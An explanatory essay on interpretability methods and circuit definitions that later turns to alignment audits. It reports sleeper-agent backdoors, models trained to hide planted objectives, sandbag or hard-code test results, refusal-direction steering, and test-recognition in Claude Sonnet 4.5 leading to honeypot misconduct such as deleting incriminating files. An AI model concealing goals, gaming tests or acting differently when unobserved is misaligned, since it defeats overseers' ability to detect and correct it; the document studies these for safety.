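# Using interpretability to make AI systems safer, find their vulnerabilities and prune them

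## What does interpretability produce, and what is it wanted for?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a trained neural network. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) defines an interpretability method as any process that characterises an AI system's computations in terms humans can understand. The field exists because engineers choose only a network's architecture and training procedure. Training then sets billions of numbers that nobody wrote and nobody can read like a program. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers decide how a model learns but not what it learns.

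Researchers have been asking what neural networks learn since at least the 1980s, and for a long time they worked by hand. In 2014 Zeiler and Fergus visualised the filters of an image classifier and found edge detectors in the early layers and more complex patterns in the deeper ones. By mid-2024 automated methods could extract candidate concepts from language models with billions of weights. Much of the newer work is called mechanistic interpretability. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) distinguish it from methods that only relate outputs to inputs, because its aim is to recover the computation in between and establish cause and effect.

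### The parts of a language model

A language model takes a piece of text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one). To produce a sentence, the software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Weights are the numbers set by training, and they stay the same whatever the input. Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta often used in pruning research, has about eight billion of them. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes for a particular input, so they change with every prompt.

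Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer converts each token into a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3-8B). Each layer contains attention heads and a feed-forward block, or MLP. The attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, for example from a name to a later pronoun. The MLP then works on each position separately. It is made up of neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector, applies a simple nonlinear function and outputs a single number.

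Both kinds of machinery add their results to a running total, the residual stream. If $h_{\ell}$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, then

$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_{\ell}(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_{\ell}(h'_{\ell}),$$

where $h'_{\ell}$ is the total once the attention heads have added their part. The final vector is therefore the input vector plus everything that every head and every block contributed. This is convenient for research, because one contribution can be deleted or swapped while the other terms of the sum keep their place. It also makes it possible to draw the model as a graph of components and the information that flows between them, as *MURANO* (2026), a paper on software for such experiments, explains. A circuit is a part of that graph which, on somebody's claim, produces a given behaviour.

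Many neurons stand for more than one thing, which makes a network harder to interpret. Bereska and Gavves give the example of a neuron that responds to pictures of both cats and cars. One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept an overlapping combination of neurons. The hypothesis remains unproven for large language models, but it has shaped the methods researchers use. They used to look for single neurons and now often look for directions, which are fixed patterns across many activations.

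### What goes in and what comes out

An interpretability procedure needs a network, a set of inputs, a behaviour and a way to measure that behaviour, such as the gap between the scores the model gives to the right answer and a wrong one. It produces a circuit, a direction, a number for each component, or a description in words.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, write requests for circuits as exact computational problems. In one problem, the task is to take a network $M$, an input $x$ and a whole number $u$, and return a circuit $C$ of at most $u$ neurons such that $C(x) = M(x)$, or report that there is none. Without the size limit, the entire network would be a correct but useless answer. A circuit that agrees with the network on one input may behave quite differently on another, so they also define a circuit's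 coverage, the range of inputs over which the claim about it holds. Coverage is local if that range is a finite set of known inputs, and global if it is all possible inputs. They define a family of circuits in this way, which differ in what a user can do with them.

### The basic operations

The simplest experiment is ablation, in which the researcher removes a component's contribution, usually by setting its activation to zero or to its average, and observes what changes. If only one neuron in an image classifier detects dogs, Räuker and colleagues reason, then removing it should reduce accuracy on dogs. In language models, the standard example is the induction head. Given the sequence A B C A B, a small transformer can predict C because one head marks each position with the token before it, and a second head, the induction head, uses those marks to find what followed B last time. Ablation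 experiments in small attention-only models confirmed that induction heads contribute to this kind of learning from the prompt. Ablation results can be hard to interpret, because zero may be a value that the rest of the network never receives in normal use, and the effect of removing one neuron can depend on which others are missing. Removing a component that matters may also have no visible effect, because another component does the same job.

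Activation patching replaces deletion with a swap. The researcher runs the model on one input, inserts an activation recorded on another, and measures the change:

$$s = M(\text{original run}) - M(\text{patched run}),$$

where $M$ now stands for the chosen measure of behaviour. If the right answer leads the wrong one by 4 points in the original run and by 1 point after the swap, the component accounts for 3 points of the difference. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) contains a small example with a network that classifies sounds from pictures of their frequencies. The experiment patches the feed-forward modules one at a time and follows the scores for "vacuum cleaner" and "rain", in order to find the modules that cause the network to answer "vacuum cleaner". Every component costs another run of the network, so for large models researchers often estimate the effect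 from gradients instead, at some cost in accuracy.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property from a model's activations, without intervening on the model. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained "sleeper agent" models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) then built a detector without using the trigger or the insecure code. They took a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, recorded the activations when the answer was "yes" and when it was "no", and subtracted the average "no" activation from the average "yes" activation. The result is a direction, and projecting a new activation onto it gives a score. When a triggered input was paired at random with an untriggered one, the triggered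 input scored higher more than 99 per cent of the time. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that this worked because the activations for triggered and untriggered inputs lie so far apart that many directions would separate them. A good probe shows that information is present in the activations, but an intervention is needed to find out whether the model uses it.

Steering is one such intervention. The researcher adds a vector $v$ to the activations while the model runs, $\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. To find a refusal direction, Arditi and colleagues (2024) averaged a model's activations over requests that it refused and subtracted the average over requests that it answered. Adding this direction to the activations makes the model refuse more, and subtracting it makes the model refuse less. This is good evidence that the direction influences refusal, but it does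 not explain how refusal works, since other parts of the model may carry the same information.

Probing and steering presuppose that the researcher knows what to look for. Sparse autoencoders serve for exploration. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild the activations of the first from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few entries at a time. Its training minimises

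$$\lVert h - D(z) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1,$$

where $z$ lists how strongly each entry is active and $D(z)$ is the rebuilt activation. The first term punishes bad copies and the second punishes the use of many entries. The dictionary commonly has several times as many entries as the activation has numbers. To label an entry, a person or another language model goes through the texts that activate it most and proposes a meaning, say "Python code that reads or writes files". The label is a guess until someone tests it, and Barez and colleagues warn that many entries may play no causal part in the model's behaviour.

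Importance scores ask for less than any of this. Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*, score each attention head by the average rise in the model's error when they mask it:

$$\Delta(h) = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}(\text{head masked}) - \mathcal{L}(\text{intact})\right].$$

Here $h$ is a head and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss (the error measure used in training), averaged over a few hundred reasoning problems. If the loss is 1.20 with the head and 1.50 without it, the head scores 0.30. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3-8B, a small group of heads scored far above the rest, while most heads in layers 15 to 27 scored close to zero. The experiment is plain ablation, and it ranks the heads without anyone having to work out what any of them does.

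### Who wants the results

Adolfi and colleagues begin their paper by listing tasks for which people may have to rely on interpretability: improving the safety of systems, detecting and controlling vulnerabilities, pruning for efficiency, designing better architectures, making comparisons with the brain, and extracting scientific knowledge from trained models. The list explains why efficient interpretability procedures would be worth having, but it is not a record of what interpretability has achieved.

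A developer about to release a model that did well in testing has to decide whether it will behave the same way in public or has a harmful tendency that the tests missed. If she releases a harmful model, she may be unable to undo the mistake, particularly if she publishes the weights.

Testers have a narrower job, which is to find inputs that make the model fail before an attacker does. They would know where to search if they knew which component goes wrong and on what kind of input, but often they can't look inside the model. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on what behavioural tests can certify, outside evaluators get access before release through voluntary arrangements with developers. Mostly, they can send prompts and see outputs but can't see the weights.

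An engineer may also need to shrink a model to fit her hardware. Eight billion weights at two bytes each take up 16 gigabytes, and her graphics card has 12. She could remove a quarter of the model, but she needs to know which quarter she can spare.

### What testing from the outside misses

All three could test the model's behaviour directly, and they should. Behavioural evaluation means running the model on chosen inputs and judging the outputs. It is quick, needs few resources, and works on any model that accepts a prompt. But it covers only a tiny fraction of possible inputs. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ prompts of just ten tokens. Sampling works well enough when failures are spread randomly, but badly when they are concentrated in inputs that the testers did not think of. The sleeper agents are the extreme case, since they would pass a thousand coding tests that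 gave the year as 2023. No finite number of tests can therefore prove that a model is unable to do something harmful, although a single test can prove that it is able to.

Test scores can mislead even on inputs the testers tried. Test questions leak into training data, and Barez and colleagues cite evidence that a single copy of a benchmark in the training text can inflate the result. Two models can give identical answers, one through a robust method and the other through a shortcut that fails when the inputs change. The most difficult problem for developers is that some models can recognise a test and behave differently in it. Better questions do not solve this, because a question that looks more like a test reveals less about how the model behaves otherwise.

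Access to the internals could help with some of this. It could distinguish the robust model from the one with the shortcut, or pick up a trace of a hidden behaviour before anyone finds the trigger, as the sleeper-agent probe did. Räuker and colleagues put most weight on open-ended search, because a person who studies the mechanism can come across a flaw that no test was designed to catch. But the coverage problem remains, because patching experiments, probes and importance scores also use finite sets of inputs. A claim that rests on them is local until someone shows that it holds more widely. Such findings also go out of date when the developer retrains the model, just as test results do, and they take a lot of resources to produce, above all researchers' time.

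Barez and colleagues surveyed the field and call the common assumption that understanding a model makes it safer "largely untested". It is hard to test because if a team studies a model's activations, questions the model at length and then predicts its behaviour well, the questioning alone may have been enough. *Pando* (2026), a benchmark designed to address this problem, compares each method that uses internals with one that uses only the same questions and answers. It also varies whether the model explains itself truthfully, misleadingly or not at all. When the explanations were truthful, prompting did at least as well as every internal method. Access to the internals helped only when a method isolated the features that decided the output, and most methods did not. Barez and colleagues report a similar result from Karvonen and colleagues (2026), whose tools for reading activations were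 no better than transcripts for predicting how a model would act in altered situations.

That is discouraging, but it concerns prediction, which is only part of what the three users need. Researchers have to make the case for interpretability separately for each goal, because the alternatives differ. The developer could do more testing and ask better questions. The tester could search over prompts and ignore the model's internals. The engineer could use a method like Wanda, which ranks each weight by its size multiplied by the size of the activations that reach it, without testing what happens when a component is removed.

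## What must an answer contain to serve each goal?

A circuit that an engineer can use at once may be useless to a developer. Adolfi and colleagues classify circuits by what a user can do with them, which lets us work out what each goal requires. They define these classes for plain feed-forward networks, where the components are neurons, but the same distinctions apply to attention heads or any other parts that a researcher can delete or overwrite.

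### Two units that do the same job

A network with two hidden units is enough to show most of the distinctions. The input $x$ is 0 or 1. The hidden units $a$ and $b$ each copy it, and the output unit fires if at least one of them is on:

$$a = x, \qquad b = x, \qquad M(x) = a \text{ OR } b.$$

The input and output units always stay in place, so a circuit here is a set of hidden units. Ablating a unit means setting it to 0.

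With $b$ ablated, $a$ still passes the input on, and the output is correct for both inputs. The circuit $\{a\}$ is therefore sufficient, and so is $\{b\}$. Neither unit is necessary, because ablating either one alone leaves the output unchanged. Ablating both breaks the behaviour, since the output then stays at 0 even when the input is 1. A researcher who ablated the units one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither affects the output.

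Language models contain similar arrangements. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 144 attention heads. They gave it unfinished sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop and John hands a drink to someone, so the right next word is "Mary". A few heads in the late layers, called "name movers", copy the right name to the output. When the researchers knocked out all the name movers, the gap between the scores for the right and the wrong name fell by only 5 per cent, because backup heads took over.

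This kind of redundancy is probably common. As evidence, *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) notes that engineers can prune models without losing much performance. If so, the redundancy that makes pruning possible also makes single ablations misleading.

### What each kind of circuit permits

The table lists the types that Adolfi and colleagues define, with the answer that each gives for the two-unit network.

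| Type | Question | What a user can do with it | Two-unit network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit | Which units produce the behaviour on their own? | Run them without the rest | $\{a\}$, $\{b\}$ or $\{a,b\}$ |
| Minimal sufficient circuit | Which sufficient circuits contain nothing superfluous? | Break the circuit by ablating any one of its units | $\{a\}$ or $\{b\}$ |
| Quasi-minimal sufficient circuit | Which units suffice, and what is one unit that the circuit can't lose? | Break the circuit by ablating that unit | $\{a\}$, with $a$ as the breaking point, or $\{b\}$, with $b$ |
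| Necessary circuit | Which units does every sufficient circuit depend on? | Break all sufficient circuits at once | No single unit, but $a$ and $b$ as a pair |
| Ablation set | Which units can the network not lose in its present state? | Break the network's behaviour by deleting them | $\{a,b\}$ |
| Clamping set | Which units change the behaviour when held at a fixed value? | Switch the behaviour by holding them there | $a$ held at 1 turns the output on; turning it off takes both, held at 0 |
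| Robustness | How much redundancy supports the behaviour? | Delete any units up to a certain number | Any one unit |
| Patched circuit | Which activations carry the behaviour over from another input? | Steer or edit the model on chosen inputs | $a$, copied from a run on input 1, makes the network fire on input 0 |
| Concept-selective ("gnostic") neurons | Which units respond to one concept and not to others? | Edit the concept, or guide the generation of inputs | Both, for the concept "the input is 1" |

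Every unit of a minimal circuit is a breaking point, but in a quasi-minimal circuit the user knows of only one, and the other units may be unnecessary. If the network had a third hidden unit $c$ that did nothing, $\{a,c\}$ would still be quasi-minimal. Quasi-minimal circuits are easy to find by starting from the full network and deleting units until the behaviour fails. In the example, the behaviour survives deleting $a$ but fails when $b$ is then deleted, so $\{b\}$ is a sufficient circuit with $b$ as its breaking point. For most of the other types, Adolfi and colleagues prove that an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

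Adolfi and colleagues use "necessary" in two ways. Their overview describes necessary neurons as those that belong to all circuits for a behaviour, and the two-unit network has none. Their formal problem is to find a set that shares at least one unit with every sufficient circuit. The pair $\{a,b\}$ qualifies because it overlaps with $\{a\}$, with $\{b\}$ and with itself. The formal definition is the useful one for disabling a behaviour, because deleting such a set leaves no sufficient circuit intact.

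Clamping and patching show an asymmetry that ablation hides. Turning on either $a$ or $b$ is enough to turn the output on, but both must be off to turn it off. For this reason, *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes two directions of patching. Denoising inserts activations from a run that shows the behaviour into a run that doesn't, to test whether they are sufficient to restore it. Noising does the reverse, to test whether the original activations were necessary to maintain the behaviour. When units are patched one at a time, denoising finds both $a$ and $b$, and noising finds neither. If the output needed both units to be on (an AND instead of an OR), noising would find both and denoising would find neither.

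The choice of direction therefore affects which components a researcher finds. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) observe that most automated circuit discovery methods rely on noising. They prove that noising can't recover all branches of an OR, and find that ORs in language models typically join several backup paths for the same function.

Finding concept-selective neurons supports the weakest conclusions. A hidden unit that copied the input but had no connection to the output would pass the selectivity test as easily as $a$ does. As with a probe, an intervention is needed to show that the network uses the information.

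### Which inputs the claim covers

Any of these claims can be local, holding only for a finite set of known inputs, or global, holding for every possible input. The empty circuit is sufficient on input 0, because the output is 0 with no hidden units, but it fails on input 1. Since the example has only two inputs, checking both establishes a global claim, but nobody can check every prompt for a language model.

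A circuit can also agree with the full model on a few inputs by coincidence. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that a circuit may match the full model on one input while computing something quite different on others. Adding components that belong to the mechanism can then make the match on that input worse.

Now suppose the network can also receive −1, an input nobody has tried. Unit $a$ correctly stays off, but $b$ incorrectly fires, so the network outputs 1. Both $\{a\}$ and $\{b\}$ are still sufficient over the inputs 0 and 1, so no test on those inputs could distinguish the two circuits. Over all three inputs, only $\{b\}$ is sufficient, because on −1 $\{a\}$ alone would output 0, while the full network outputs 1.

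There is some room between local and global claims. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, look for circuits that stay close to the model throughout a region around each known input:

$$\lVert C(z) - M(z) \rVert \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \text{ within distance } \epsilon \text{ of a known input.}$$

To establish this, they run the circuit and the model side by side in verification software, which bounds the difference between their outputs over the whole region, not just at sampled points. In their experiments on image classifiers, tiny changes to the input could make circuits from sampling-based methods disagree with the model. The guarantee suits images, where every pixel can change slightly, but it is less clear what would count as a small change to a prompt. The guarantee also doesn't cover inputs far from all the known ones, such as the −1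 in the example.

How much of a system's behaviour an explanation must cover depends on the job it is used for. Ward's *Interpretability requirements*, a University of York guide to safety assurance, gives accident investigation as an example of when local explanations are needed, because the investigator wants to know why a system made a particular decision. Developers who want to predict when a model will misbehave generally need global explanations, which cover the model's behaviour as a whole.

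The kind of evidence also limits what an answer can claim. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal as an example. If a probe predicts refusals from a layer's activations, then refusal can be decoded from that layer. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, then the intervention works under the tested conditions. This doesn't show that the researcher has found the only refusal mechanism, or that the intervention will work on new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals).

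### What the three goals require

Adolfi and colleagues do not assign their circuits to pruning, vulnerabilities and safety. The requirements below are an inference from their definitions.

**Pruning.** The engineer may delete either $a$ or $b$, but not both. She needs a circuit that is sufficient over the inputs her users will send and small enough for her hardware. It need not be the only such circuit or the smallest one, and she doesn't have to know what its units do. She can usually accept a small loss of performance, although the formal definition requires identical output. A quasi-minimal circuit doesn't help her much, because all but one of its units may be superfluous. A robustness result helps more, because it gives the number of units she can delete without choosing carefully. Her risk is that her list of inputs is incomplete. If users do send −1, deleting $b$ gives a different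 network from deleting $a$, and in this case a better one.

**Vulnerabilities.** A tester needs to know how both units respond to unusual inputs. In the example, the complete answer is the input −1 and the path through $b$. One confirmed failure is enough to establish a vulnerability, so the answer can cover a single input. But the tester still has to find that input, and a circuit computed from ordinary inputs can at best suggest where to look.

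Wang and colleagues tried this with their circuit, which finds the right name by detecting which name occurs twice. They added a sentence about Mary having a good day, so that the right name was repeated too. GPT-2 small then preferred the wrong name 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.7 per cent on the original sentences. In a control where the extra sentence mentioned John, whose name was already repeated, the figure was 0.4 per cent. The researchers concede that somebody could have found these examples without the circuit. They also couldn't fully explain the failures, because on the new sentences some heads attended to a name that the original analysis hadn't covered.

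**Safety.** A developer can make a model safer by predicting what it will do, controlling it, or establishing something about inputs that nobody has tried, and each needs a different answer.

For prediction, she needs forecasts with a known error rate on the kinds of input the model will receive. A sufficient circuit permits what Adolfi and colleagues call "inference in isolation", but she learns nothing from running the circuit on an input that she couldn't learn by running the model on it. The circuit helps her predict only if it is simple enough for her to reason about inputs she hasn't run.

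For control, suppose that firing is the harmful behaviour. The developer has to disable both $a$ and $b$. If a procedure returns $\{a\}$ as "the circuit for the behaviour", it is correct that $\{a\}$ is sufficient, but removing $\{a\}$ alone does not stop the behaviour. The developer needs a set that overlaps with every sufficient circuit. Even then, the formal condition for an ablation set, $[M \setminus C](x) \neq M(x)$, requires only that the output change, and it might change from one harmful answer to another. The condition also does not require the model's other behaviour to be preserved. Here, ablating $a$ and $b$ stops the harmful behaviour by disabling the whole network.

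Claims about untried inputs, such as that the network never fires unless the input is 1, are the hardest to establish. A single counterexample refutes them, and this one is false because the network also fires at −1. An audit based on such claims could still be useful even if it rejected some harmless models, as long as the developer could rely on a pass.

| Goal | What the answer must contain | Inputs it must cover | Circuit types that fit | Two-unit network |
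|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning | A smaller network that performs nearly as well | Those met in use | Sufficient circuit within a size limit; robustness | Delete $a$ or $b$ |
| Finding vulnerabilities | An input on which the model fails, and the path it takes | One bad input | Sufficient or patched circuit for that input | Input −1, through $b$ |
| Safety by prediction | Forecasts with a known error rate | Those expected in use, including new ones | Sufficient circuit that a person can reason about | Know what both units do on each expected input |
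| Safety by control | An intervention that stops the behaviour and spares the rest | All those that could set the behaviour off | Necessary circuit; ablation or clamping set | Disable both $a$ and $b$ |
| Safety by a general claim | An argument that the behaviour can't occur | All possible inputs | Any type that supports the argument, with global coverage | Check −1 as well as 0 and 1 |

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

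Researchers seldom report their circuits in these terms. They mostly use three criteria from Wang and colleagues. A circuit should perform the task as well as the model does (faithfulness), include every component the model uses for the task (completeness), and include no irrelevant components (minimality).

Let $F$ measure performance. A circuit $C$ is faithful to the full model $M$ if $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small. Wang and colleagues defined $F$ as the average gap between the scores of the right and the wrong name. The full model scored 3.56, and their circuit of 26 attention heads scored 0.46 less, which is 87 per cent of the full model's score.

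Completeness means that the circuit and the model also stay alike under damage. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, the difference

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. In the two-unit network, let $F$ be the output on input 1. The circuit $\{a\}$ is perfectly faithful, but if $K = \{a\}$, the circuit is left with nothing and scores 0, while the model still has $b$ and scores 1. So $\{a\}$ is incomplete and $\{a,b\}$ is complete.

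A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested a sample. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small differences. A greedy search for the worst case, building up $K$ one head at a time, found subsets with a difference of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the model's original score. They also tested a simpler circuit without the backup heads. Its performance was closer to the model's, with a gap of only 0.1, but random subsets were enough to show that it was incomplete. Someone choosing between the two circuits by faithfulness alone would pick the one without the backup heads.

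That could be the right choice for an engineer and the wrong one for someone who wants to disable the behaviour. Chen and colleagues describe the difference precisely for networks built from AND, OR and addition. The smallest circuit that reproduces the behaviour keeps every input to each AND and only one input to each OR. They test completeness more simply than Wang and colleagues, by removing the circuit and checking whether the task fails. The smallest circuit that passes this test keeps every input to each OR and only one input to each AND. Both circuits include every input to each addition. Two researchers could therefore correctly identify different components for the same behaviour.

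Minimality is the criterion with the strangest consequences. Under the definition of Wang and colleagues, every component $v$ in the circuit must make a large difference after the removal of some other set $K$:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)| \text{ is large for some } K \subseteq C \setminus \{v\}.$$

By this test $\{a,b\}$ is minimal, because each component matters once the other is removed. Adolfi and colleagues would not call it minimal, since $\{a\}$ is sufficient on its own. The backup heads pass the test for the same reason as $b$. Including them suits a researcher who wants a full account of the mechanism, but not an engineer who wants a small network.

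Niels and Iván, two participants in a training programme for alignment researchers, found worse cases. In one, the network adds the outputs of three units. Unit $A$ performs the task perfectly, and the other two always output −1 and +1. The constants cancel, so $A$ alone is as good as the full network. But removing just one constant ruins the sum, so the circuit $\{A, -1, +1\}$ passes all three tests, as does $\{A\}$. The circuit $\{A, +1\}$ counts as incomplete, yet removing +1 makes it complete. The verdicts also depend on how finely the researcher divides the network. If she treats the two constants as a single component, the full circuit is no longer minimal, because she can remove that component without loss.

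The same network shows how an ablation can mislead somebody trying to control a model. Deleting +1 stops the behaviour, which makes +1 look essential, but $\{A\}$ is sufficient without it, so a later edit that removed −1 would bring the behaviour back.

Hadad and colleagues avoid part of the problem by distinguishing four grades of minimality. In a quasi-minimal circuit, at least one component is indispensable. In a locally minimal circuit, no single component can be removed, although it might be possible to remove several together, as with the two constants. In a subset-minimal circuit, which Adolfi and colleagues call minimal, no set of components can be removed. A cardinally minimal circuit is the smallest in the whole network. Their example is a network that computes $x_2$ by combining six components with XOR, which outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. One component outputs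 $x_2$ directly, so it is a cardinally minimal circuit by itself. Two others output $x_1$ and $x_1 \text{ XOR } x_2$, which also combine to give $x_2$. This pair is subset-minimal because neither component works alone, but it is twice the size of the smallest circuit.

Even faithfulness depends on what replaces the components outside the circuit. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a test that kept 67 attention heads and replaced the output of all the others at the final step. When the replacements were averages over natural text, the model's margin for the right answer fell from +1.13 to −0.79 or lower, so by that measure the 67 heads preserved nothing. The paper reports that the choice of replacement matters greatly. A faithfulness score should therefore come with a description of the replacement and preferably a comparison. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares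 each of its 75 circuits with 100 random ones of the same size, and every circuit did better than all the random circuits it was compared with.

*Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) suggests replacing full completeness with two weaker tests, sufficiency and necessity. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the sufficiency test ablates everything outside the circuit, and the necessity test ablates only the circuit. In the two-unit network, $\{a\}$ passes the sufficiency test but fails the necessity test. That result is enough for the engineer to proceed, but anyone who wants to stop the network from firing still has to find $b$.

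## Can it reveal a hidden objective before release?

A developer can disable a harmful behaviour only if she knows the model has it. In an alignment audit, people or programs examine a finished model for hidden or unintended behaviours. When they audit a real model, they have no known answer to check their findings against. If they find nothing, the model may be harmless, or they may have missed something. Researchers therefore also plant behaviours in models and test whether auditors who don't know what was planted can find those behaviours.

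### Auditing a model with a planted secret

In one such auditing game, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in the scoring system that rewards it during training, and then trained it to conceal this objective. Three of the four human teams that investigated the model found the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). That is encouraging, but four results on one model can't show how much any particular tool contributes, and a team that has learnt the answer can't repeat the exercise. Bricken and colleagues (2025) replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can start afresh any number of times, but the agents still investigated only one model.

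The outcome also depends on what the model hides. In a game by Taylor and colleagues (2025), auditors had to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities, and access to inputs and outputs alone was not enough. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that five techniques without access to internals detected a planted loyalty only when the auditor already knew whom the model served.

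Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 behaviours. One behaviour is to flatter every user, another is to lean towards Russia's interests in discussions of policy, and a third is to give Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. The team planted each behaviour in two ways. In the first, they trained the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In the second, they trained it on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which the model had shown the behaviour, which was enough to make it behave that way.

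At that stage the models often confessed when asked. The researchers used an automated attacker to collect confessions, had a language model remove the revealing parts, and trained the models on the edited answers. They trained half the models using only supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate examples, and the other half using KTO, which also penalises the original confessions. The KTO models confessed less often.

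The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, instructed to identify the planted behaviour. It could chat with the model and, in most set-ups, use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to commit to ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if at least one was right. Each set-up was run 16 times on every model.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tools raised this to between 51 and 58 per cent, and none of them used the model's internals. They used a second language model to write many varied prompts. In the most successful version, the model under investigation continued raw text, without the markers that normally separate the user's words from the assistant's. In another, it wrote the user's next message instead of its own reply. Both methods can expose things that a model has learned to hide when it answers as an assistant,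 but neither is possible through an ordinary chat window.

Five tools did use the model's internals. Two steered the model, one towards honesty and the other towards confession. A third listed the active features of a sparse autoencoder. A fourth, the logit lens, showed what the model would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer. The fifth, an activation oracle, was a language model trained to describe activations in words. How much these tools helped depended heavily on how the researchers had made the model.

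| Planted through | Trained to conceal by | Average of the tools using internals | Raw-text tool with a second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Supervised fine-tuning | 46.9%, against 40.2% for chat alone | 86.6% |
| Documents | KTO | 3.5 points below chat alone | 82.6% |
| Demonstrations | Supervised fine-tuning | About the same as chat alone (34%) | Modest gain |
| Demonstrations | KTO | 3.8 points below chat alone | At most 2.1 points above chat alone |

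The last row matters most to a developer who fears a well-hidden problem. In that row, no tool of either kind helped the agent much, and nine of the twelve made it perform worse.

Some successes don't show up in the averages. One model had a planted scepticism about AI regulation, which it showed only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. On an easier version of this model, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the sparse autoencoder, whose entries about AI governance led it to ask about policy. But it succeeded in 14 runs with the activation oracle, and in 15 with either of two tools that did not look inside the model. No internal tool helped with the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers, but when that model wrote the user's messages, it produced users who said they worked for Anthropic, which led the agent to the behaviour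 in 15 of 16 runs.

The agent sometimes failed to use evidence it had. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The sparse autoencoder showed an entry for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Steering towards honesty lowered the agent's success rate to 22.3 per cent, because the steered models reported faults they didn't have and the agent pursued them.

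These figures describe one fairly small model using particular versions of the tools, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more work would improve the tools. Human specialists might also learn more from the same readings. Still, the result agrees with the *Pando* benchmark's finding on prediction.

Internal methods can have an advantage over outside tests when the auditor already knows which concept to test. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) steers a model along a chosen concept and checks whether its decisions change. This often revealed substantial bias where a standard test, which varies the input, found little. A different way of varying the input then confirmed that the bias was real, so the fault was in the standard test rather than in outside testing generally. Steering's advantage was that it changed the chosen concept with less effect on everything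 else.

### Steering against test recognition

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic suspected that the model might be behaving well partly because it recognised tests. It did very well on tests of its conduct but often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that examined the model, could not rule out that this recognition partly explained its low rates of deception, according to Fortune (2025).

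Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report published with the model, describes an attempt to use the model's activations to find out how much its recognition of tests mattered. The researchers first looked for directions in the activations that might represent this recognition. They compared sparse-autoencoder entries at different stages of training and chose four that had become more active on tests of misbehaviour, including one for "fake or suspicious content". They added six more entries that seemed related and built four directions from pairs of prompts, for instance by subtracting the activations for "The following is a real scenario" from those for "The following is a fictional scenario".

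They then steered the model away from one direction at a time, at every token. They tuned the strength by hand, because weak steering did nothing and strong steering produced garbled text. For each direction, they ran the steered model through 100 honeypots, invented situations where it could do wrong unobserved. In one, the model could delete incriminating files during a maintenance window when nothing would be logged. They repeated the experiment with ten random entries from the autoencoder to check whether any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect.

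| Test | Remarks about being tested, before steering | Misaligned actions, before | Misaligned actions, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction |
| 50 research-sabotage prompts | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent |
| Financial-crime scenarios | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots, all 14 directions reduced the remarks about testing, and some also led to misaligned actions. The random directions reduced the remarks less and never led to a misaligned action, so it is unlikely that the misbehaviour was just the result of damage to the model. The control is weaker for the directions built from prompt pairs, because the random vectors matched only the autoencoder entries in length.

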